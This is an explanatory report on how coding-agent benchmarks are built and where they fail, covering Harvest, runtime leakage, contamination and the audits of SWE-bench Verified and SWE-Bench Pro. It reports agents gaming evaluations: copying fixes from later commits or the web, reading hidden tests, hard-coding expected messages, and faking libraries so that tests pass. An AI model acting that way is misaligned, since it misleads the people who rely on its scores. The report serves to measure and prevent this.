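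The tasks that Harvest loses to such conflicts are probably not random. Changes in frequently edited files should conflict first, so the tasks that survive in a fixed copy of the benchmark would increasingly come from code that nobody is working on.

### From developers' requests to 132 tasks

Because tasks keep dropping out, the team has to rebuild Harvest regularly. Checking every task by hand each time would take too long, so they automated the work in a process called REAP:

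1. Match each conversation between a developer and Meta's coding assistant with the change that resulted from it. The assistant logs which of its suggestions end up in the merged code. The team excludes changes that came from more than one conversation, and for this version of Harvest they used only conversations with a single request.
2. Remove requests that mention the identification number of the finished change, since the agent could use it to look up the answer. Remove automatic messages as well.
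3. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 read up to 4,000 characters of each request and assign it to one of 17 types. Bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) stay. Requests for documentation, explanations or purely visual changes go, because tests can't judge them reliably.
4. Back out the change from the current code, and drop the task if there is a conflict.
5. Use one of Meta's services to find tests that the changed files are likely to affect. A second classifier, also built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the change and the tests and discards any test that doesn't depend on the changed code.
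6. Run the remaining tests three times on the code without the change, and count only the third run.

This process reduced tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks. The team had first tried running the tests once before checking whether they were relevant, but this let in unrelated tests that later passed even when an agent had done nothing, which inflated the scores. Checking relevance first also produced more tasks (132 compared with 108), although it kept only about 60% of the tasks that involved deleting unused code.

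The three-run check would still count a test as fail-to-pass if it passed twice and then failed at random on the third run. To reduce this risk, the team checks the log for machine faults and excludes tests that Meta has already marked as unreliable. They rely on Meta's record that each test last passed on the current code, rather than rerunning the tests with the change in place.

Two of the researchers checked the classifiers by hand. The first classifier matched their agreed answer on 87 of 100 requests. It rejected ten usable requests and accepted three unusable ones, so most of its mistakes only made the benchmark smaller. The two researchers had agreed with each other on 85% of the requests before discussing their differences.

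The humans found it harder to judge whether a test was relevant, and initially agreed on only 70% of 50 cases. The second classifier matched their final answer in 43 of the 50. Three of the 25 tests it accepted had no real connection to the change. With so few cases, the true share of irrelevant tests among those it accepts could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. However, an irrelevant test gets into the benchmark only if it also fails on the third run.

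### What Harvest measured

Jha and colleagues tested five models, whose average solve rates over three runs ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, nearly tied with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind.

The tasks differ from those in most public benchmarks. The largest share are in Hack, a language Meta developed, and no type of work makes up more than a quarter of the total. The median change is 39 lines, but the largest is 77,879. Half the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a narrow patch could pass without doing everything the developer wanted.

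Harvest also leaves out much of what developers do with an assistant. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks built from complete records of work with coding agents. In 87.6% of these tasks, developers had added, clarified or revised requirements after the first message, and about 14% extended over more than one session. Harvest excludes both kinds of work, so its solve rates apply to requests that were clear enough to complete in one go.

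Keeping the current tools also has drawbacks. Agents can still search Meta's record of past changes. Jha and colleagues also warn that a tool for displaying local edits might show the agent the backed-out change, which is the answer in reverse.

### Rewinding and backing out compared

Lu and colleagues, of ShanghaiTech University and ByteDance, use developers' own sessions, so they don't have to back out changes. They rewind the repository to the commit before the work began and save an image that runs without a network. Developers often use tools on their computers that the project's files don't list, such as a database program. The team has a language model find these tools in the session's command log, then checks that each tool's name appears there, in case the model invented it.

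This method has been used for 242 tasks from 61 public repositories and for a private set from company records. It excludes any task that needs outside credentials or hardware that can't be reproduced. The same approach would not work at Meta, because its tools depend on live services throughout.

| | Rewinding | Backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the original moment | The source code matches. Packages and tools match only if the builders restore them. | One change is missing, and the rest of the code is newer than the request. |
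| Working tools | Tools must run on old code, and services that index current code give misleading answers. | Current search, build and error-checking tools all work. |
| Repeatability next year | Good, if someone keeps the image and the tests need no outside services. | Poor, because the surrounding code and tools will have changed. |
| Loss of tasks | Mostly at the start, when an old environment can't be rebuilt. | Continuous, as later edits conflict with the old changes. |
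| Later code that may hint at the answer | Absent from the files, though builders must also remove later commits from the history. | Present, including any newer code that imitates or uses the change. |

Neither method restores edits the developer had not yet committed when asking for help. Jha and colleagues plan to restore them from recordings of the developer's workspace.

Jha and colleagues don't measure how much hints in newer code help agents on Harvest. Such hints matter more for estimating how often agents would have succeeded when the developer made the request than for comparing agents on the same day, since agents tested on the same day all see the same code.

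A team that rewinds the repository can choose between a static and an evergreen benchmark, but a team that backs changes out of the current code can only have an evergreen one. Even if a task never runs into a conflict, the code around it will be different six months later and the tools it was built for may have expired, so the team has to keep rebuilding the benchmark to keep it usable.

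## How can a rewound repository give away the answer?

Checking out an old commit changes the files in the project folder, but it doesn't delete any commits from Git's record. In the shop example, an agent that starts from commit D sees code that can't read "1,200.00". Commit S, which contains the fix, may still be in the record. If it is, the agent can find it by listing every stored commit, then copy the fix.

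*Runtime leakage* occurs when the agent gets access to the solution during the test, through its environment or the network. Unlike training contamination, it affects new tasks as easily as old ones.

### Later commits left in the record

The SWE-rebench team found this out with tasks that were only weeks old. In one run that Badertdinov describes, Claude Code listed all the stored commits, found the later one with the fix, and copied the fix. Git normally lists only the commits leading up to the current one, so a benchmark builder can easily overlook the later ones.

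A 2025 report from Meta had already pointed out leaked answers, and SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from the benchmark's images, with more cleaning in early 2026, but Cursor was still using older images when Jain studied the problem. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a comparison of agent harnesses, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) also found later commits in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The code that built the images cleaned the history of Python projects only. For other projects, it removed the link to the original repository but left the stored commits. Some task descriptions also mentioned a pull request number, which an agent could use to find the right commit.

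The same fault appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI designed as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and many fixes span several files. Much of the evidence on runtime leakage comes from this benchmark.

### The web and the grader's own files

After the SWE-rebench team removed the later commits, Claude Code used its web tool to read the original issue and the pull request discussion. When the team restricted that tool, the agent downloaded the same pages from the command line. It also read the project's current tests, including those for the fix.

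*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a similar run on a security bug in xz, a Go package for compressed files. After reading the bug report, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the last one fetched the developers' patch. The agent's patch passed every test, and its final message said that it had followed the existing fix and gave the fix's web address.

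Other people's copies of a benchmark can also give away the answer. One agent in Jain's study found a website that displayed the hidden tests and the reference patch. Another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the expected error message.

A benchmark's own files can also contain the answer. In an early version of their test harness, Le and colleagues told the agent to look in a folder for build instructions. The folder also held the reference patch and the hidden tests, and the agent had permission to read everything in it. On a bug in the programming language PHP, the agent's edits were identical to the reference patch. The team now gives the agent a separate folder with only the files it is supposed to see.

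Search indexes and notes about the code can also reveal the answer, though less obviously. If someone generates a guide to the shop's software today, it might mention that the price function removes commas. An agent that receives this guide with the old code learns the fix without opening a later commit. HumanEvo's search of the latest code helped models in much the same way.

| Where the answer may be | What the agent can learn | How builders remove it |
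|---|---|---|
| Stored commits and branches | The exact fix, or later work that depends on it | Delete later commits, or all history |
| The web | The fix, its discussion and the new tests | Block the network and any web tools that run elsewhere |
| Installed software | Whether the bug has been fixed, as with the jq image | Install versions from the right date |
| The grader's files | The reference patch and hidden tests | Keep them out of the agent's container |
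| Indexes and notes | The names and purposes of newer code | Build them from the old code only |
| The task description | The files to edit, or the fix itself | Rewrite the description or delete the hints |

### How much leakage raises scores

Jain measured leakage at Cursor in two ways. First, an auditing agent read the transcripts of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and everything Claude did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that Claude had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's later history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

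Jain also reran the benchmark with a stricter test harness, which replaced the repository's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved sites that supply software packages. The score of Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The stricter harness blocked access to both the history and the web, so the results don't show how much each contributed. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of later commits. They blocked internet access throughout and ran each model five times on SWE-Bench Pro, both in the public containers and in "sanitized" ones, which had the same files and earlier history but no later commits or development branches.

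In the main comparison of 13 models, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost more than about one point. In a separate test of four open-weight Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points.

Claw-SWE-Bench also removed only the later commits. It ran eight models on the 300 multilingual tasks, once with those commits and once without, using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness. No model scored higher without the commits, and Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 points.

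| Study and benchmark | What the team removed | Model | Fall in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, SWE-Bench Pro | All history and most network access | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |
| | | Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 |
| | | Opus 4.6 | under 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | Later commits | Qwen3-Coder Next | 14.4 |
| | | Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| | | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |
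| Zheng and colleagues, SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |
| | | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 |
| | | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 |

The smaller differences from single runs may be due to chance. A two-point difference on 300 tasks is six tasks, and models vary by about that much from run to run. Opus 4.7's loss of 24 tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing in Jain's test but 6.9 points in Gupta and colleagues' test, although Jain removed more. The two teams used different agent harnesses and instructions, which could explain the difference. Jain found that agents looked for the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they told agents to inspect a file's history before editing it. Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8% with those instructions in the public containers, compared with 49.7% with its ordinary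 instructions in the sanitized containers. The size of the leak therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the benchmark or the model.

Jain concludes that newer models exploit leaks far more than older ones. The Claude results support this, but the GPT models generally had smaller gaps and showed no similar rise. Effort also made a difference on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings and 9.1 at the highest.

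A still newer model looked things up much less often in another test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with network access on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a corrected version of the benchmark with 642 tasks. The model contacted a site that hosts code in only 32 runs, and in 25 of them it downloaded the task's own repository. The tasks and agent harness were different, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.8, but they suggest that the behaviour needn't become more common with each new model.

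Leakage can reverse a ranking when it helps some models more than others. In Jain's multilingual test, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 Max by 2.8 points under the usual conditions and trailed it by 4.5 under the strict ones. In Gupta and colleagues' public containers, Qwen3-Coder Next scored 57.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 57.5%, but Qwen3-Coder Next was seven points behind without the later commits. A company choosing between either pair from the original scores could have picked the model that was better at finding old fixes.

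### Why the score fell by only 14 points

Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs but lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so, because it could have solved many of those tasks without it.

The model passed about 637 of the 731 tasks under the usual conditions. If it retrieved the fix for 63% of these, it did so on about 401 tasks. The 14.1-point fall in its pass rate equals about 103 tasks. Even if it had copied the fix for all 103, it could still solve the other 298 of those 401 tasks, or 74%.

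Dan and colleagues found something similar while revising SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model, which they don't name, had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks (68%).

Gupta and colleagues also counted the successful runs in which an agent had opened the exact commit containing the fix. GPT-5.4 did this on 5.3% of the tasks, but its score fell by only 3.3 points in the sanitized containers. Opus 4.6 did it on 4.7% of the tasks, and its score fell by 6.9 points. The count excludes runs in which the agent learned the answer only from a nearby commit, a release or another branch, which may explain why Opus 4.6 lost more than 4.7 points.

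The fall in score estimates how much the leak inflated the result. The share of passes that used a retrieved fix matters even if the score barely changes, because those passes don't demonstrate an ability to solve the task. If a company wants to know whether an agent can fix a particular kind of bug, for example, a run in which the agent copied the answer doesn't help the company find out. Such a run is also a poor example for training another model to solve problems.

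### Deleting all history or only the later part

All these builders remove the commits after the base commit, but they differ on whether to keep the earlier ones. Jain deletes the whole history while the agent works, then restores it for scoring so that the tests run as usual. Le and colleagues also remove the earlier history, leaving the agent a single commit. Badertdinov, Gupta and the Claw-SWE-Bench team keep the history up to the base commit.

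The case for keeping the commit history is that developers use it. An old commit may explain why someone wrote a strange line of code, or show how the team fixed a similar bug. Without the history, an agent has less information than the developer who did the original work. Some of the fall in Jain's strict test could therefore come from losing legitimate clues.

Le and colleagues give an example that favours deletion, from bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report said that an earlier problem, issue 56, had returned. The agent searched the history for issue 56, found the old fix and made nearly the same edits, because the new bug needed the same change. Le and colleagues count this as leakage, though they add that a developer would have done the same.

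It's more reasonable to count finding the old commit as a success if the benchmark tests everyday software work, because the commit existed when the developers fixed the bug and finding it was part of the job. The commit does spoil a test of whether a model can devise a repair by itself. Benchmark builders have to decide which of these they're testing before they decide what to delete.

*SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents understand a project's development, keeps some of the repository's history for one type of task and removes all of it for another. In the first, the agent gets a report of something that used to work and has to identify the commit that broke it. This requires earlier history, so the benchmark keeps everything up to a cutoff around the time of the report. In the second, the agent gets the old files without any history and predicts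 which of the project's automatic checks a requested change will trigger.

Keeping the earlier history takes more care than deleting everything. In the shop example, it is safer to keep only the commits that lead up to D, which are A, B and C, and delete every other branch than to keep everything older than D. Developers often work on a fix for days before it reaches the main branch, so a cutoff by date can leave part of the fix in the repository. It would keep f1, the first attempt at the comma fix, if the developer had saved it before a colleague merged D.

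Removing a branch's name may leave its commits in storage, where an agent that knows a commit's identifier can open it. Xiao and colleagues therefore check, before using each package, that the commit they want the agent to find is available and that the next commit on the main line after the cutoff is not.

### What closing the network costs

Benchmark builders also differ in how much network access they block. Dan and colleagues allow connections only to the model while the agent is working. They also turn off web tools that run outside the container, since blocking the container's connections wouldn't affect those tools.

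Jain's strict harness also lets agents download packages from approved sites, which helps with tasks that need a missing library. But if the project is itself a published package, an agent can download a newer release that contains the fix. Blocking packages released after a cutoff date reduces this risk.

A stricter block makes the test less like ordinary work, in which agents normally read documentation, look up unfamiliar error messages and install software. A score from a closed container measures how well an agent does without any of this, and may underrate an agent that is particularly good at finding information. Jain gives this as one reason for preferring private tasks such as those in CursorBench, where agents can keep their usual tools because the fix isn't public.

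A closed network can lead agents to cheat in other ways. Some agents that Dan and colleagues tested couldn't download a fix, so they altered the container's copy of a library or set up a fake version. The tests then passed in that container, although the agent's patch didn't include these changes. Dan and colleagues now apply the patch in a fresh container before grading it, as the BeyondSWE team does.

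Neither measure helps if builders have overlooked a source of leaked answers, so Jain and Badertdinov also recommend reading transcripts, which can show that an agent copied a fix even when its patch looks ordinary. But an auditor has to judge whether the agent used what it found. Jain used an agent as the auditor and reports no check of its judgments against those of human reviewers.

### When the task description contains the solution

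The request itself can explain the fix, even when every outside source is blocked. A GitHub issue may include a suggested patch, and a description written from the pull request can follow the developer's edits too closely.

Dan and colleagues found task descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro that gave away where to make the change. The description of one task from Tutanota, an email service, named the function to change, the error-handling block to edit and the call inside that block. The revised description specifies only which error users of the code should receive when decryption fails, so the agent has to find out where to make the change.

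The reviewing engineers required each task description to mention any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. They repaired 18 tasks that gave away too much and discarded four. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference patch, then had to solve each revised task from its description alone.

Descriptions with too little information were a much larger problem. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the description never mentioned. Deleting every hint would have made this worse, since an exact name or error message can be both a hint and a requirement. It is also hard to tell the two apart. Of the automated review's warnings that the engineers rejected, the most common kind was about leaked solutions.

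Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation*, measured how much the wording of a task description affects a model's results. They took past pull requests from DragonFly, a database, and React, a library for building websites, and described each one at four levels of detail. The shortest description was close to the pull request's title, and the longest included partial hints about the fix. Three Claude models had to name the files that needed changing. The team scored the answers from 0 to 1 on a measure called F1, which is high only if the model names most of the right files and few wrong ones.

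| Description of the DragonFly tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: little more than the title | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Concise: the type of problem and a little about where it is | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Contextual: the problem and the part of the project affected | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Guided: the above, with partial hints about the fix | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The weaker model with the most detailed description did far better than the stronger model with the shortest one. Naming the right files is easier than writing a working fix, so the effect on a normal benchmark score may be smaller. Even so, two benchmarks built from the same pull requests could give very different scores if their builders wrote the descriptions differently.

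### Freezing everything at one date

Sun and colleagues designed their benchmark to test tools that give an agent extra knowledge about a project, such as a search index or a map of its modules. Such a tool would have an unfair advantage if it had processed the finished changes. Their *time-consistent protocol* prevents this with a single cutoff, T0:

1. Freeze the repository as it was at T0.
2. Build every index, map and set of notes from material that existed at T0. Later files, pull requests, review comments and test results are off limits.
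3. Take the tasks from pull requests that developers merged after T0 and up to a later date, T1.
4. Run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the extra knowledge, keeping the model, the descriptions and the environment the same.

If the shop's cutoff were commit C, an index could include refunds, because that code is already there, but not the comma fix, which would be one of the tasks.

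A team with some of the same members applied the whole protocol in *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They froze DragonFly at the start of 2026 and React in mid-December 2025, then took 50 later pull requests from each. They built the indexes from the frozen files alone and confirmed that every pull request was merged after the cutoff. They also used a program to remove file names, folder paths and newly created names from the descriptions.

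Opus 4.6 scored an average of 0.44 on DragonFly without extra knowledge and 0.51 with the team's own map of the project's modules. On React, the map raised its score from 0.28 to 0.32. A simpler index of functions and the calls between them helped slightly on DragonFly and not at all on React. Everything else was the same, so the differences are a fair estimate of how much the map and the index each helped the model find the right files.

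Removing file names from the descriptions also seems to have made the tasks much harder. With the most detailed descriptions and no index, Opus 4.6 scored 0.54 on DragonFly and 0.34 on React, compared with 0.81 on both in the earlier study. The two studies used different sets of pull requests, so the removed names may not account for the whole drop.

A single cutoff takes less work than preparing a separate index for each task's base commit, but it makes the starting code less accurate. A pull request merged months after T0 may build on work that the frozen repository doesn't contain, and its tests may not run there. This matters less when an agent only has to name files than when it has to produce a working patch. Builders of a benchmark that runs tests can apply the same rule separately to each task, using that task's base commit as T0 and building the index from that version of the code.

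The protocol controls what the agent and its tools can consult, but the model may have trained on material from after T0. Running the same model with and without an index partly corrects for this, because any remembered fixes are available in both conditions. But if the model remembers which files to change, the index will look less useful than it would on work the model has never seen.

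## What happens to a fixed set of tasks as it ages?

A static benchmark gives every model the same test. If researchers keep the results for each task, they can compare this month's model with one from two years ago, even if nobody can run the old model any more.

Using the same tasks also makes small differences easier to detect. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) ran seven models five times each on a fixed set of 100 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 40.0%, with a margin of 4.3. These ranges overlap, but most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same for both models. Compared task by task, Fable led by 6.5 points, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

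People also have time to find the faults in a fixed set. Teams that ran SWE-bench's tasks for years discovered the leftover commits and wrong package versions described earlier, which they or the maintainers could then repair.

### How a fixed set loses its value

The best-known problem is training contamination, which becomes more likely with each new generation of models. Some benchmark builders mark their files with a canary string, a unique piece of text that AI developers can use to filter those files out of training data. The original pull request has no such string, so this filter doesn't catch it.

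A benchmark can also become saturated, even if no model has ever seen its tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest achievable score. Nearly half of the 60 language model benchmarks it examined were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. If the best models have similar scores well below the highest achievable score, the paper calls this stagnation instead. The models may have reached their limits, or the remaining tasks may be faulty.

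Developers can also tune an agent to a benchmark by watching it fail, adjusting its instructions, tools or time limits, and trying again. Some of these changes also help on other tasks, but others only suit that benchmark's quirks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, call this "benchmark-specific adaptation".

Nadgir and colleagues looked for signs that agents had been tuned to CORE-Bench, which asks them to rerun the code from scientific papers. The best agent scored 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks. The researchers then gave 12 agents 19 similar tasks, mostly from fields the original didn't cover, such as physics and engineering. The top five again scored near the ceiling, so tuning to the original fields probably doesn't explain the high scores. But the new tasks had the same format, so tuning to the format would have helped with both sets.

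### SWE-bench Verified from launch to withdrawal

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by filtering an older static set, SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks. Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This ruled out 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest.

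One rejected task came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. But the test required a warning to users that the setting would be removed, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

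Scores on the benchmark became a standard part of AI companies' model announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the tasks. On February 23, it published its findings, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

### The audit of the hardest tasks

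OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
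| Narrow tests, which require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for something the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

A SWE-bench task from pylint, a Python code checker, has a narrow test. The issue asks for pylint's diagram tool to show type annotations. The developers wrote a function for this, get_annotation, and the test file imports it by name. An agent that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails before any test runs. SWE-bench's filter for missing names was supposed to remove such tasks, but it did not remove this one.

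One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has wide tests. The pull request behind the task fixed three separate faults in a function, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only one, so models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 struggled with them. Even a strong model fails impossible tasks, so this sample was likely to contain more of them than the full benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. Few of the other 362 can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests too weak to catch a wrong patch. To find those, OpenAI would also have had to audit the tasks o3 solved.

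### Evidence that models remember the tasks

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from Django, has tests that require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, and this memory of a later release helped it pass a faulty test.

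OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the reference patch and the tests, and 15 turns to elicit memorized details from the other model. A judge model rated how much memorized detail each answer contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself.

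One of these tasks is to stop Django from querying its database when someone logs in without a username. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2 for the code change, giving it the task's identifier and part of that description. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact lines the developers had added. Those lines stop the login if either the username or the password is missing, and the prompt hadn't mentioned passwords.

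A good programmer might also have thought of the password, but Gemini's answer on another Django task is harder to explain without memorization. Given only the task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the exact edit, including the line numbers.

This is good evidence that the training data for all three models included some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score.

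Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested memory in a way that allows comparison with other tasks. They gave ten models the project's name and the text of an issue, but no code and no list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it matched any file in the reference patch. Since some issues mention the file, they also reported results for those that don't. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified:

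| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, issues that don't mention the file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from three of the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| pandas and PyTorch, two popular projects outside SWE-bench | 52% | 46% |

The newer issues are the most useful comparison because they come from the same projects. The 17-point drop on them suggests that o3 had memorised particular tasks, since familiarity with how Django organises its files should have helped about equally on old and new Django issues. But o3 still named the right file for 59% of the newer issues, so much of its success on SWE-bench Verified may come from familiarity with the projects, which an experienced developer would also have.

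Other differences could account for part of the drop. Reviewers had selected the SWE-bench Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. The newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when o3 was trained. But some of the newer issues may have been in o3's training data, because Liang and colleagues only required them to be newer than SWE-bench. If so, the comparison understates the effect of memory.

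In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted a function from a file and asked models to write the missing function. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the developers' version. The highest share was 35.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.3% on newer tasks from the same projects. Two correct versions of a function often share code, but that alone doesn't explain why the overlap was nearly twice as high on the older tasks.

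Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a much wider gap with a stricter question. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name every file that the fix had changed. For comparison they used issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other popular projects, and two batches from SWE-rebench. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

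| Source of the issues | Every changed file, from the issue alone | At least one changed file, from the issue alone | At least one changed file, with a list of all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12% | 34% | 74% |

The gap between 65% on SWE-bench Verified and 12% on BeetleBox exaggerates the role of memory. Most fixes in SWE-bench Verified seem to change a single file, while many in BeetleBox change several, which makes it harder to name them all. When naming one correct file was enough, the gap shrank from 53 percentage points to 30.

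The last column shows that Claude did slightly better on the January tasks from SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified once it had a list of the project's files. This suggests that the gap without the list came mainly from how well Claude knew the projects' file names. It could have learned those from the projects' code and documentation without seeing the benchmark's tasks.

None of these experiments measured whether the models could fix the bugs. OpenAI's probe and the drop on newer issues from the same projects make it very likely that models remember some of SWE-bench Verified, but how many points this adds to any score is still unknown.

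### SWE-Bench Pro's defences

When OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed to resist contamination. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI, which keeps them for later comparison with the public set |
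| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale AI, which publishes the scores |

The open-source projects in SWE-Bench Pro all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected the licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Deng and colleagues also left out the smallest fixes. The average fix in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified change only one or two lines.

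Each task description includes an added list of requirements and the names of any functions or classes the tests call, to make the tests fair. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Tests from an ordinary pull request can therefore depend heavily on details that the original description leaves out.

A licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading public code, so this defence was always partial. OpenAI's February probe found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that by April, OpenAI was attaching a note about evidence of memorization to its own SWE-Bench Pro score.

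The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved in that time, but some agents also found the fixes in the repository's later commits or on the web (see the previous section).

In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

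Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate covers the entire public set, though nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. When Dan and colleagues made SWE-Bench Pro V2, they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That count includes every task-specific edit, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the tasks were broken. For 223 tasks, they only changed files used in grading, for instance to run fewer irrelevant tests.

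### How a score can reach 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because OpenAI counted a task as broken if its result was unreliable in either direction. Some of these tasks have tests that miss part of the requested change, so an incomplete patch passes and the score is too high.

Agents can also pass tests that reject correct solutions. Suppose the hidden test for the shop's comma fix called a function named remove_commas, which the description didn't mention. Most agents would fail, but one might choose that name by luck or because the shop's other functions have similar names. Another might remember the name from training or find it by looking up the fix.

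The published figures give a minimum for how often this happened. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks. Even if the model resolved every sound task, the rest of its passes must have come from broken ones:

| | Using the agents' review | Using the engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
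| Fewest passes on tasks with other faults | about 26 | about 36 |

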